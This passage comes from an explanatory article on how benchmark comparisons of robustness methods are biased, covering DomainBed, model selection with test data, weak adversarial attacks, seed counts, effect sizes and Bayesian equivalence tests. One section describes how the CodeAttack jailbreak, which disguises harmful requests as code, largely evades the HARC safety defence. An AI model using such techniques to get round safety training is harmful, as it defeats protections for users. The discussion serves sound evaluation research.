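| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 87.8 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | Style of image | 65.5 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | – | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | Style of image | – | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Average of all seven | | – | 66.6 | 67.5 |

ERM beat the best earlier result on three of the four data sets with a published comparison. The exception was PACS, where RSC's developers had reported 87.8% for their method. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2%, slightly below ERM.

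Some of ERM's improvement came from using a larger network. Some earlier papers had used ResNet-18, and replacing it with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any method's average lead over ERM in DomainBed. The change of network can't explain RSC's decline, because its developers had also used ResNet-50.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average and that no improvement was statistically significant. Their own results contain one exception to the first claim, CORAL's 1.8-point lead under leave-one-domain-out validation. They also note that most of the methods can behave like ERM under some hyperparameters, for example when an added penalty has zero weight. A fair search should therefore produce many near-ties.

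CORAL's lead is also small but recurring. It won on five data sets and tied on two, which gives p = 0.0625 if the ties are dropped. In the 2020 version, its average lead was only 0.2 points, with five wins and two losses (p = 0.45). DomainBed shows that little of the large gains researchers had claimed for such methods remains in a fair comparison, but it doesn't show that CORAL has no advantage.

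### Choosing models with test data

ERM's average depends heavily on how the researcher selects the model. It is 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 66.6% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with oracle selection. A paper that used oracle selection for a new method and training-domain validation for ERM would give the new method an advantage of about two points.

The 2021 results show how using different model selection methods would change a ranking. If the thirteen alternatives use oracle selection and ERM uses training-domain validation, all thirteen beat ERM, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. If every method uses training-domain validation, only four beat ERM. If every method uses oracle selection, two beat ERM and two tie with it.

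The problem persists in recent work. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compares its method, SaCRL, with ERM on the twelve domains of PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. SaCRL wins all twelve comparisons, by 3.2 points on average, and a sign test would give p = 0.0005. But Behnam and Wang state that they chose the weight of SaCRL's penalty from four values by accuracy on the test domain, and ERM has no such penalty to adjust.

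A lead of 3.2 points is unlikely to come from luck in choosing among four values, since the best of four equally good values is expected to be only about one standard deviation above average. Oracle selection can also benefit from real differences between the values, though by an unknown amount. The ERM baseline was also much weaker than DomainBed's. Behnam and Wang kept the pretrained ResNet-18 frozen and trained only a small network on top, which gave ERM 62.2% on PACS and SaCRL 64.3%, whereas ERM had reached 79.1% in DomainBed by fine-tuning a ResNet-18. When Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network in one test, with photographs as the missing domain, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. They note that this domain leaves little room for improvement, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage would survive fine-tuning elsewhere.

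Copying a baseline's score from another paper can also create a mismatch. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes most of its comparison scores from earlier publications. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published accuracies on Terra Incognita of 56.4% for the method IB-ERM and 46.1% for ERM, a lead of 10.3 points. In the paper's own reruns, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, a lead of 1.3 points. Different selection rules could explain much of the original gap, since ERM scored 53.0% on this data set in DomainBed with oracle selection.

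### Does the DomainBed result still hold?

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026), a much larger study of a different task, reached a similar conclusion. It included 410,400 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The experiments tested models on unfamiliar data sets and with the phone in unfamiliar positions on the body. None of the twelve alternative training objectives was significantly better than ERM on average in either test.

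Combinations of methods did better. ERM++, a version of ERM with a more careful training procedure, gained 0.8 points on unfamiliar data sets, which was not significant. Adding DDG, which adapts the network's filters to each input, increased the gain to 2.9 points, which was significant. Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by test accuracy, so picking out the top ones probably inflates their gains somewhat. But all ten of the best combinations for unfamiliar data sets include DDG, so its benefit is unlikely to be a chance result of one combination.

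*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) challenges the DomainBed result more directly, reporting that its method beats ERM on every real-world data set in DomainBed. All methods had 20 configurations, but the comparison used oracle selection, so it shows what the method could achieve if a user already had labelled examples from the new domain.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects to average accuracy as a measure, arguing that it can hide improvements on the hardest domains. Those improvements would matter to a user who fears rare failures. But the objection doesn't show that the earlier claims of higher average accuracy were right, and a worst-case measure is convincing only if researchers choose it before seeing which method it favors.

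*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooling all the data, as ERM does, is not optimal when the relationship between inputs and labels changes from domain to domain. A model can then do better by using information about which domain an input comes from. DomainBed's methods don't receive such information about the test domain, so the proof doesn't contradict DomainBed's results.

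### An attack that fails against one defence

Adversarial benchmarks can be biased. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. If a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. It fails even if another attack could find a harmful change. Because the defence's design causes the failure, it recurs in much the same way with every seed and on every data set.

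Suppose a small change could fool either of two models on half of the test images. An attack that finds every such change puts the robust accuracy of both at 50%. If the attack misses one in five of them on model A but none on model B, A's measured accuracy is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%, a lead of ten points. Missing just one in a hundred on A would give it a lead of half a point.

Many defences published in the 2010s withstood the standard attacks of the time, then failed against attacks that other researchers designed specifically for them. In response, RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning, including one that doesn't use gradients. It also restricts entries to types of model on which these attacks are reasonably reliable. This makes the comparison fairer, but a fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness. Good practice is therefore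 to add an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Some simple checks can reveal a weak attack. Accuracy should fall toward zero as the permitted change to the input grows, and an attack with more steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one with fewer. The ranking should also hold under a stronger attack, unlike LIET's lead over NuAT, which disappeared under AutoAttack.

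Tests of language models have the same weakness. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model so that its internal signals for recognizing harm and for refusing become active together. They tested it against four existing methods for getting around safety training, but not against attacks designed to defeat HARC. One of the four, CodeAttack, disguises a request as computer code and barely triggers either signal. On a Llama model, HARC reduced the average success rate of the other three attacks from 46% to 3%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. An attacker who knew how HARC works would have good reason to look for more attacks that barely trigger either signal.

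### Three seeds for one method and one for the others

The main comparison in *HARC* uses one run per method. Chua and colleagues also trained their own method with three seeds and report that its results varied little, but a comparison also depends on how much the baselines vary.

If two methods have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 1.41σ. With three runs of one method and one of the other, the standard error is 1.15σ, and with three of each it is 0.82σ. Because the baseline was run only once, the standard error can't fall below σ however many times HARC is run. A baseline may also vary more between runs than HARC does, and extra HARC runs can't show whether it does.

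Chance variation between training runs matters more when the margin is small. On a Qwen model, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against HARC and 50.9% against Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence that also alters a model's internal signals. One unlucky run probably doesn't explain a gap that large. On the Llama model the rates were 9.2% and 12.0%, and without repeated runs of Circuit Breakers we can't tell whether chance alone would often produce such a gap.

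If a researcher runs one method more times than another and reports the best run of each, the comparison favors the method with more runs. The best of three runs is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the method's mean, so a method with three runs would usually beat an equally good baseline with one. Chua and colleagues avoided this bias by using a single run of every method in their main table.

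Training data can also differ. HARC and the ordinary supervised fine-tuning baseline used the same training examples, so the gap between them reflects HARC's changes to the training objective. Another baseline, DPO, used a different data set, so the gap between it and HARC could come from the method, the data, or both.

### Gains that shrank, and benchmarks left out

Research on mathematical reasoning shows that evaluation settings alone can produce apparent progress. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models with the same software, hardware and scoring rules. Developers can favor their own models through such settings in robustness research too.

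Several of the models came from further training of R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over ten repeated evaluations:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
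| R1-Distill | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

None of the Open-RS models was significantly better than R1-Distill, but the gains of DeepScaleR and of several models trained by supervised fine-tuning held up in both years. OpenThinker, one of the fine-tuned models, beat the model it started from on all six tests.

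Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, altered scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware altered them by up to 8. If developers find good settings for their own model but copy the original model's score from elsewhere, they may mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of training. The ten evaluations don't include any new training runs.

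Hochlehnert and colleagues also found a case where the ranking depended on the choice of benchmarks. OpenThinker2 scored 15 to 23 points higher than OpenThinker on three benchmarks but 4 to 9 points lower on the other three, which its developers had left out of their announcement.

A method can win every reported benchmark by chance if its team leaves out the ones it lost. Suppose that two equally good methods compete on twelve independent benchmarks and that the team behind one of them reports only six. Its method wins at least six of the twelve 61% of the time, and the team can then report six wins in six, for which a sign test gives p = 0.031. A team may also leave out results in good faith, by deciding that a benchmark is unsuitable after its method does badly there, when it wouldn't have looked for faults if the method had won.

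### Controls

Researchers can guard against most of these problems, although each control leaves something uncontrolled:

| Control | Bias it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal search budgets | More tuning for one method | A search range that suits one method |
| A selection rule fixed in advance | Choosing models or rules by their test scores | A rule that happens to suit one method |
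| Rerunning the baselines | Differences in network, data and software | A poor implementation of a baseline |
| Removing components one at a time | Credit for the wrong part of a method | Parts that work only together |
| Independent replication | Developers' extra care with their own method | Flaws in the benchmark itself |

The selection rule can change a method's score even if the training runs stay the same. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only which saved state of each model they used. Among the states with nearly the best validation accuracy, they picked the one with the most trustworthy probabilities. Over 360 runs, average test accuracy rose by 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50), about half of method A's 0.4-point lead in the invented example. They developed the rule on PACS and tested it on two other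 data sets, but they hadn't fixed one part of it beforehand and label the comparisons that depend on that part exploratory.

Removing a component from a method can change how we explain its result, even if the result stays the same. HARC acts on a model's signals both while the model reads a request and while it writes a response. When Chua and colleagues trained versions that acted at only one of these stages, the attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did against the full version, but the full version refused the fewest harmless requests. Acting at both stages seems to reduce unnecessary refusals rather than improve robustness to the four attacks.

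Replication is more useful when the people repeating the experiment have no method of their own in the comparison. Researchers who rerun a rival's method may tune it less carefully than its developers did, so a drop in its score could come from the tuning or from the method itself. A shared protocol, such as the one Dong and colleagues used for MMDG-Bench, reduces this problem. But a replication can still share the original experiment's flaws. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed doesn't address what pretrained networks may already have learned about the test domains, and repeating the experiment with the same networks wouldn't fix that.

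### Can equal budgets be unfair?

Equal tuning budgets can favor methods that are easy to tune. Suppose two methods reach the same accuracy at their best, but 20% of configurations in the search range work well for method A and only 5% for method B. Twenty random trials have a 99% chance of including at least one good configuration for A, but only a 64% chance for B. A will therefore tend to rank higher on every benchmark. With 60 trials each, B's chance rises to 95% and most of A's advantage disappears.

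Methods do seem to differ in this way. Across all the configurations Napoli and Borin tried on unfamiliar data sets, 48% of ERM++ runs beat plain ERM, but only 21% of VREx runs did. VREx, which penalizes differences in error between domains, was on average 7.0 points worse than ERM. Yet it was part of the second-best combination for unfamiliar phone positions, so a method with a poor average over many configurations can still do well with the right ones.

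Whether A's advantage is unfair depends on the claim. For a user who can run only 20 trials, A is the better choice. To claim that A would also win after thorough tuning, researchers need a larger search, or at least evidence that more trials wouldn't help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that searching beyond 20 configurations did not significantly improve their results. Researchers can make both claims testable by reporting the best score after 5, 10, 20 and more trials, which would show whether B was catching up when the search ended.

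## How large is the advantage, and when does a small one matter?

A training method can be truly better than another and still not be worth using. Whether it is worth using depends on how large its advantage is, how much harm failures would cause, and how much effort it would take to switch methods. Researchers can measure the size of the advantage in several ways.

### Four measures of one lead

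In the first setting of the invented example, method A scores 71.4% and method B 70.8%, and single runs of either method vary by about 0.6 points. There are four common ways to describe this lead:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 71.4 − 70.8 | 0.6 |
| Relative reduction in failures | 0.6/29.2 | 2.1% |
| Standardized difference | 0.6/0.6 | 1.0 |
| Probability that a new run of A beats a new run of B | Φ(1.0/√2) | 76% |

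The first two measures describe how many errors a user would avoid. The other two compare the lead with the run-to-run variation. A lead can be large by all four measures, as DACE's was over MAGIC on disguised harmful requests. DACE's rate of unsafe responses was 12.8 points, or 65%, lower than MAGIC's. That difference is more than ten times the run-to-run variation, so a new DACE run would almost certainly beat a new MAGIC run.

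Measures of a lead's size often disagree when the lead is small. The standardized difference is the margin divided by a standard deviation, and there may be several standard deviations to choose from. Method A's average lead of 0.4 points is 0.67 standard deviations if the divisor is the run-to-run variation, 1.1 if it is the variation of the margins between settings, and 0.03 if it is the variation of A's scores between settings. By a common convention in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so the same lead could be called medium, large or negligible. Primbs, Pennington and Lakens (2022) reject such labels in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, arguing that "small" and "large" have no meaning outside a particular theoretical and empirical context.

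A standardized difference can also be large just because results vary little between training runs. For Le and Cao's digit-recognition networks, a gain of 0.1 points in accuracy would be 1.8 standard deviations, while a gain of ten points in the share of provably safe images could be as little as 0.35 standard deviations.

The win probability is easier to interpret, especially for someone who will train only one model. But it stops being informative once one method nearly always wins. Any lead of 3.3 standard deviations gives a win probability of 99%, whether that lead is 0.2 points or 20 points.

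### One point at 50% and at 2%

The same number of percentage points can also mean different things at different failure rates:

| Failure rate, B to A | Failures avoided per 1,000 inputs | Relative reduction | Chance of 50 successes in a row, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 10 | 2% | Practically zero for both |
| 2% to 1% | 10 | 50% | 36% to 61% |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 0.1 | 50% | 99.0% to 99.5% |

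Reducing the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures, so a user can expect one failure per 100 inputs instead of one per 50. If a task has 50 independent steps and any failure ruins it, the success rate rises from 36% to 61%. Reducing the failure rate from 50% to 49% barely changes how often the system fails, and the system remains useless for such a task.

Wainer makes the same point about averages. An algorithm that scores 78% and 96% on two data sets has the same average as one that scores 76% and 98%, but Wainer considers the second better because an improvement from 96% to 98% is more significant than one from 76% to 78%.

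Whether a user should agree depends on how failures cause harm. If every failure does the same harm and both data sets represent the same number of inputs, the two algorithms are equally good, because they make the same total number of errors. The relative reduction matters more when a single failure ruins a whole chain of steps, or when users will rely on a system only if it almost never fails.

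A relative reduction can also exaggerate an advantage. The last two rows of the table both show a 50% reduction, but in the last row this means only one fewer failure per 10,000 inputs. Reporting both methods' failure rates prevents this, because readers can then calculate the difference and the ratio.

### Winning three times out of four

Bouthillier and colleagues base their decision rule on the win probability, which is the probability that method A beats method B. They train both methods repeatedly, with a new data split and new random choices each time, and count how often A beats B on the same split. They then bootstrap a 95% confidence interval for the win probability. The result is significant if the lower end of the interval is above 50%, and meaningful if the upper end is above a threshold (they propose 75%). They recommend calling A better only if the result is both significant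 and meaningful.

If the two methods' runs are independent and vary equally, a method needs a lead of 0.95 standard deviations for a win probability of 75%. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, that is 0.57 points. Method A's lead of 0.6 points in the first setting is just above this, but its average lead of 0.4 points gives a win probability of only 68%.

The rule is lenient when there are few runs because it uses the upper end of the interval. If A wins 34 of 50 comparisons, or 68%, the interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so A passes both tests even though its observed win rate is below 75%. If A wins 136 of 200 comparisons, also 68%, the interval narrows to between 62% and 74%, and A fails the second test. "Meaningful" therefore means that the data have not ruled out a win probability of 75%. A would need about 43 wins in 50 to show that its true win probability is above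 75%.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated three ways of deciding which method is better, and counted an advantage as worth detecting if the true win probability was at least 75%:

| Decision based on | False alarms when the methods are equal | Worthwhile advantages missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum lead | Under 5% | About 90% |
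| Win probability, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The fixed minimum lead missed so many better methods because it was set at about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. A lead that large corresponds to a win probability of 92%, so methods that would win between 75% and 92% of the time usually failed to reach it.

The 75% threshold is based on experience with five tasks, where it separated published improvements well from random fluctuation. Bouthillier and colleagues leave the final value to the research community. Whatever the threshold, a win probability measures how reliably one method beats another, not how much a user gains. Jordan measured a run-to-run variation of 0.15 points for an image classifier, so a lead of 0.14 points would be enough to reach 75%. For Le and Cao's digit networks, the variation was 28.9 points, so a method would need a lead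 of 28 points.

### The average advantage and the next setting

Suppose that A and B compete in 20 independent settings. A's margins average 0.3 points and have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is 0.4/√20 = 0.089 points. For 20 settings, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.093, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.3 ± 2.093 × 0.089, or 0.11 to 0.49 points.

The interval excludes zero (p = 0.003), so A's average advantage is probably real. But it describes the average over all settings of this kind. A user with one new setting needs a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between settings:

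0.3 ± 2.093 × 0.4 × √(1 + 1/20), or −0.56 to 1.16 points.

If the margins are roughly normal and new settings resemble the others, B will come out ahead in about 24% of them. Testing more settings would not change this figure much. With 80 settings and the same average and standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow to between 0.21 and 0.39 points, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.50 to 1.10.

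The prediction interval is for a newly measured margin, so it includes random variation between training runs. If each score is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, this variation accounts for 0.144 of the observed variance of 0.4² = 0.16, leaving 0.016 for real differences between settings. A's true advantage in a new setting would then probably be between about 0 and 0.6 points. This estimate is rough because 20 settings are too few to measure the variance precisely, and the true advantage could vary as much as the measured margins do.

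Now suppose that differences of less than half a point don't matter to the user. An equivalence test can show whether A's average advantage is smaller than that. It reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the difference is at least half a point in one direction or the other, and the data must contradict both possibilities to reject that assumption. The observed average of 0.3 is closer to the upper limit of 0.5, and lies (0.5 − 0.3)/0.089 = 2.24 standard errors below it, which gives p = 0.019. A's average advantage is therefore statistically significant, but also significantly smaller than half a point, so it is too small to matter to this user.

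The equivalence test applies only to the average. A would still show a measured lead of more than half a point in about a third of new settings, and switching to A could be worthwhile if it is truly that much better in the user's own setting.

### Bayesian tests of practical equivalence

*Time for a change*, a tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues, recommends Bayesian tests for such questions. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of difference between the methods is before the experiment, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Researchers can then calculate the probability that method A is better, that method B is better, or that the difference lies within a range of practical equivalence. For classification accuracy, the tutorial uses a range of one percentage point either way.

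The Bayesian sign test puts each setting in one of three categories: B better, practically equivalent or A better. The unknowns are the three categories' shares of all possible settings. The prior adds half an observation with a margin of zero, which counts toward equivalence. The posterior for the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions that add up to one, and its parameters are the three resulting counts. A computer draws many sets of shares from the posterior and records which category is largest in each.

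These are the results for the ten settings of the invented example, with four different ranges:

| Range of equivalence | B better | Equivalent | A better | Most probable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 points | 1 | 1 | 8 | A better (99%) |
| ±0.45 points | 0 | 4 | 6 | A better (69%) |
| ±0.5 points | 0 | 6 | 4 | Equivalent (79%) |
| ±1 point | 0 | 10 | 0 | Equivalent (100%) |

Two of the margins are exactly 0.5 points, so widening the range from 0.45 to 0.5 changes the conclusion. Someone who chose the range after seeing the data could report either result, just as they could with a threshold for ties. The result in the last row is also too certain. No setting fell outside the range and the prior adds weight only inside it, so the test assigns zero probability to a practically important difference in the next setting.

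The Bayesian signed-rank test also uses the size of the margins. For every pair of settings, including each setting paired with itself, it averages the two margins and checks whether the average falls below, inside or above the range. A large loss can therefore outweigh a small win. Unlike the ordinary Wilcoxon test, this test doesn't assume that the margins are symmetric.

*Time for a change* applies the ordinary and Bayesian signed-rank tests to five classification programs on 54 data sets. J48 is a decision tree, and J48gr is a version with extra branches. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are refinements of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

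| First and second program | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and J48gr | Below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | Below 0.001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.46 | 23% | 0% | 77% |

The two pairs with tiny p-values lead to opposite practical conclusions. J48gr beats J48 on most data sets, but nearly always by less than a point, while AODE's advantage over naive Bayes is probably large enough to matter. Of the two pairs with high p-values, AODE and hidden naive Bayes are probably equivalent, but naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly aren't, though it is unclear which is better.

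These percentages give the probability that an outcome is the most likely one, not the probability that it will occur. In one simulated draw from *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016), the next data set has a 67% chance of showing equivalence, a 28% chance of favoring one program and a 5% chance of favoring the other. Because equivalence is the most likely outcome, the whole draw counts toward it. The reported probability of equivalence can therefore be 100% even if there are important differences on a substantial minority of data sets.

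### Shrinking noisy margins

Both Bayesian rank tests take each data set's average margin at face value. Corani and colleagues instead use a hierarchical model that allows for the noise in each margin. In its simplest form, it replaces the measured margin xᵢ in setting i with

wxᵢ + (1 − w)x̄, where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²).

Here x̄ is the average margin over all settings, σ₀² is the variance of the true advantage across settings, and σₙ² is the variance due to noise. Statisticians call this pull toward the average "shrinkage".

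In the example with 20 settings, σ₀² is 0.016 and σₙ² is 0.144, so w = 0.1. A measured lead of 1.1 points for A shrinks to an estimated 0.38 points, and a measured loss of 0.4 points becomes an estimated advantage of 0.23 points. Estimating an advantage where A lost is reasonable if the settings are similar, because a loss of 0.4 points is then more likely to be noise than a real disadvantage.

Corani and colleagues prove that, if the variances are known, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error from σₙ² to wσₙ². They also tested it in simulations where the true differences formed two clusters, around 0.5 and 2 points, although their model assumes a single peak. The measured margins had a typical error of 1.9 points. Shrinkage reduced this to 1.3 points with five data sets. With fifty, the error fell to 1.1 points, because more data sets give a better estimate of how much the true differences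 vary.

Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it can hide much of a real failure by A in a setting where the measurement is noisy. Corani and colleagues reduce this risk by modelling the true differences with a Student distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values. It is still wise to report the measured margins beside the shrunken ones, and to do additional runs in any setting where A appears to fail.

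In their simulations, when two classifiers differed by only half a point on average, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of experiments with 50 data sets. The hierarchical model, with its one-point range of equivalence, never reported a practical difference and declared the classifiers equivalent in about 40% of the experiments. But the range made the model less likely than the Wilcoxon test to detect a true difference of 1.5 points, which is just outside it. Above two points, the two methods detected differences about equally well.

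Both the hierarchical model and the Bayesian signed-rank test indicate that J48 and J48gr are equivalent. The result stays the same when the range that counts as equivalent is half a point instead of one. The recurring ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance, but even a user who cared about half a point would have little reason to prefer J48gr.

### How much depends on the prior and the model?

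The prior of the Bayesian signed-rank test has little effect when there are many data sets. *Time for a change* moved the prior's half-observation from zero to an extreme win for one program, then to an extreme win for the other. None of the probabilities for the ten pairs of programs changed by more than about six percentage points. The prior matters more when there are few settings. In the ten invented results, with a range of half a point, moving the half-observation to A's side lowers the probability of equivalence from 79% to 69%.

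The hierarchical model is more sensitive to its prior for how common extreme differences are. When Corani and colleagues compared hidden naive Bayes with J48, the probability that hidden naive Bayes was better by enough to matter in practice was 87% under one reasonable prior and 95% under another. A researcher who required 95% would have reached a decision only with the second prior.

The choice of statistical model can matter even more. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives AODE a 91% probability of being practically better than J48, but the hierarchical model gives it only 46% and gives equivalence 51%. *Time for a change* favors the hierarchical model when its longer computing time is acceptable, because that model allows for noise.

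The range usually has the weakest justification. Wainer objects that *Time for a change* gives no reason for choosing one percentage point, and that most other measures have no agreed range. In a robustness benchmark with failure rates from 1% to 60%, using a single range in percentage points could mean that halving a rare failure counts as no improvement. A range based on the relative reduction in failures, or a separate range for each type of failure, would avoid this.

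### Fourteen classifiers, three of them nearly equal

In *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, Wainer (2016) tried to base the range on data. Wainer split each data set in half, trained classifiers on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. For the three most accurate classifiers on each data set, the error rate typically changed by 1.12 points after the swap. Wainer treated differences smaller than this as irrelevant, because a user should expect changes of that size whenever the data change.

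Random forests had the best average rank, 3.04, followed by support vector machines with a radial kernel (3.36) and gradient boosting (3.41). The differences between the three were not significant. Wainer then used a Bayesian model to calculate the probability that the difference between two classifiers' error rates was irrelevant, and repeated the calculation with a range half as wide:

| Pair | Within 1.12 points | Within 0.56 points |
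|---|---|---|
| Random forest and radial support vector machine | 83% | 51% |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 74% | 41% |
| Radial support vector machine and gradient boosting | 64% | 33% |
| Gradient boosting and polynomial support vector machine | 72% | 40% |

The last pair differed significantly in average rank (p = 0.02), but the difference in error rates was probably too small to matter by Wainer's standard. These probabilities also depend on the statistical model. When Wainer replaced the normal distribution with one that allows for extreme errors, the probability that the top three were equivalent rose to practically 100%.

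If the top three classifiers are equivalent, users can choose among them by computing time. The radial support vector machine, which ranked second, was significantly faster than the random forest, both in training and testing a single model and in searching for hyperparameters. Users with limited computing time have a good reason to choose it.

But Wainer's threshold measures how unpredictable error rates are and doesn't account for how much errors matter. When the data change, the error rates of two classifiers often rise or fall together, so a classifier that is half a point better may well stay half a point better. A consistent advantage also adds up over many uses, whereas the changes in error rate after the swap go in both directions and largely cancel.

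### When small advantages add up

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, shows how much accumulation can matter. Abelson, a psychologist, asked how much of the variation in a single attempt to hit a baseball comes from differences in skill between professional players. If players get a hit in 27% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between players, skill explains

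0.025²/(0.27 × 0.73) = 0.0032,

or about a third of 1% of the variance. Abelson put the question to members of Yale's psychology department. The median of their 61 answers was 25%, about 75 times too high.

Skill still matters over a season because luck averages out. Over 500 attempts, the variance due to luck in a player's average is 500 times smaller than in one attempt, and skill explains about 61% of the differences between players' averages. James Hanley, a biostatistician, argued in an unpublished reply to Abelson that the paradox is smaller than it seems, since any single hit-or-miss outcome is bound to be hard to predict.

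Wide deployment has a similar effect. A lead of 0.3 percentage points makes almost no difference to one answer, but it prevents about 3,000 failures in a million answers. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* similarly describes a correlation of 0.05 as very small for single events but potentially consequential before long. For two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a win probability of only 53%. Both works require the effect to be reliably estimated, because an error in the estimate accumulates too.

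A small difference can also matter when failures are rare but severe. Lane, in *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, gives the example of aspirin, which roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained only 0.11% of the variance in who had one. A training method that halved the rate of a dangerous failure could be valuable even if its average score hardly changed.

Such an advantage is hard to demonstrate with an ordinary benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in failures from 2% to 1%, a researcher needs about 2,300 independent test inputs per method. Detecting a reduction from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000, and that calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. Tests that concentrate on situations where the failure is likely can reduce the number of inputs needed, but they don't directly measure how often the failure would happen in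 normal use.

Small effects can also help test a causal hypothesis. Prentice and Miller's *When small effects are impressive* (1992) argues that a small effect can show that its cause is important if a minimal intervention produced it, or if the outcome is hard to influence. Zwaan (2013) illustrates this with priming, in which people respond faster to a word after seeing a related one. Priming is about twice as strong when people decide whether a string of letters is a word as when they read a word aloud (0.33 against 0.16 standard deviations). Zwaan finds the weaker effect more impressive, because people can read a word aloud without thinking about its meaning.

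A researcher might predict that changing a single term in a loss function will improve robustness to noise but not to blur. If the results match, even a gain of 0.2 points supports the explanation behind the prediction, whether or not anyone should use the method. But a gain this small requires especially careful controls, because a slight difference in tuning could produce one as large.

### Critics of small effects

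Psychologists have argued about how far to take this reasoning. *Small Effects*, by Götz and colleagues, argues that psychology is probably like genetics, where complex traits have many causes that each contribute little. Journals that demand large effects reward exaggerated results and overlook the small ones that are most likely to be real. Robustness research may have the same problem if reviewers expect every new method to beat the baseline by several points.

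Primbs and colleagues reply that a claim that a small effect matters needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out to be false. Otherwise, they warn, the argument becomes a "blanket justification" for any small effect. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, add that researchers who argue that small effects accumulate should also look for mechanisms that reduce an effect outside the experiment.

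When a language model is attacked repeatedly, a small advantage in robustness can add up or almost disappear, depending on who is attacking and how often they can try. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate of a single attack from 10% to 9%. Over a million independent attacks by different people, that prevents about 10,000 successes. But if one attacker can try 50 times and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.5% to 99.1%.

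Davis-Stober and colleagues (2023) compared published estimates with a baseline in which conclusions are random. They found that studies of small effects in psychology, neuroscience and medicine could be indistinguishable from that baseline, even if all the effects were real. This is a reason to estimate a training method's small lead precisely before multiplying it by a million users.

### Costs and larger alternatives

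Suppose that switching to method A costs $50,000 once and that each failure costs 50 cents. A lead of 0.3 points saves 0.003 × $0.50, or 0.15 cents per input, so the switch pays for itself after about 33 million inputs. Given the confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.49 points, it could take from about 20 to 91 million. If each failure cost $50 instead, a lead of 0.3 points would repay the switch after about 330,000 inputs.

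Wide deployment helps only if the cost doesn't grow with use. If method A's models are slower and add 0.2 cents to the cost of every input, A loses money at 50 cents per failure, and more use increases the loss. Side effects belong in the same calculation. If a defence prevents ten harmful responses per million but refuses 10,000 more harmless requests, whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is.

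A small advantage may also take too much effort or compute compared with other ways to improve robustness. In DomainBed, a larger network helped more than any of the special methods, as did additional training data in MMDG-Bench's HAC tests. A team that can make only one change should usually try the larger network or the additional data first. If A is compatible with the other change and adds almost no effort or compute, the team can use both, but it would have to test whether A still leads, since MOOSA lost its lead when the base network changed.
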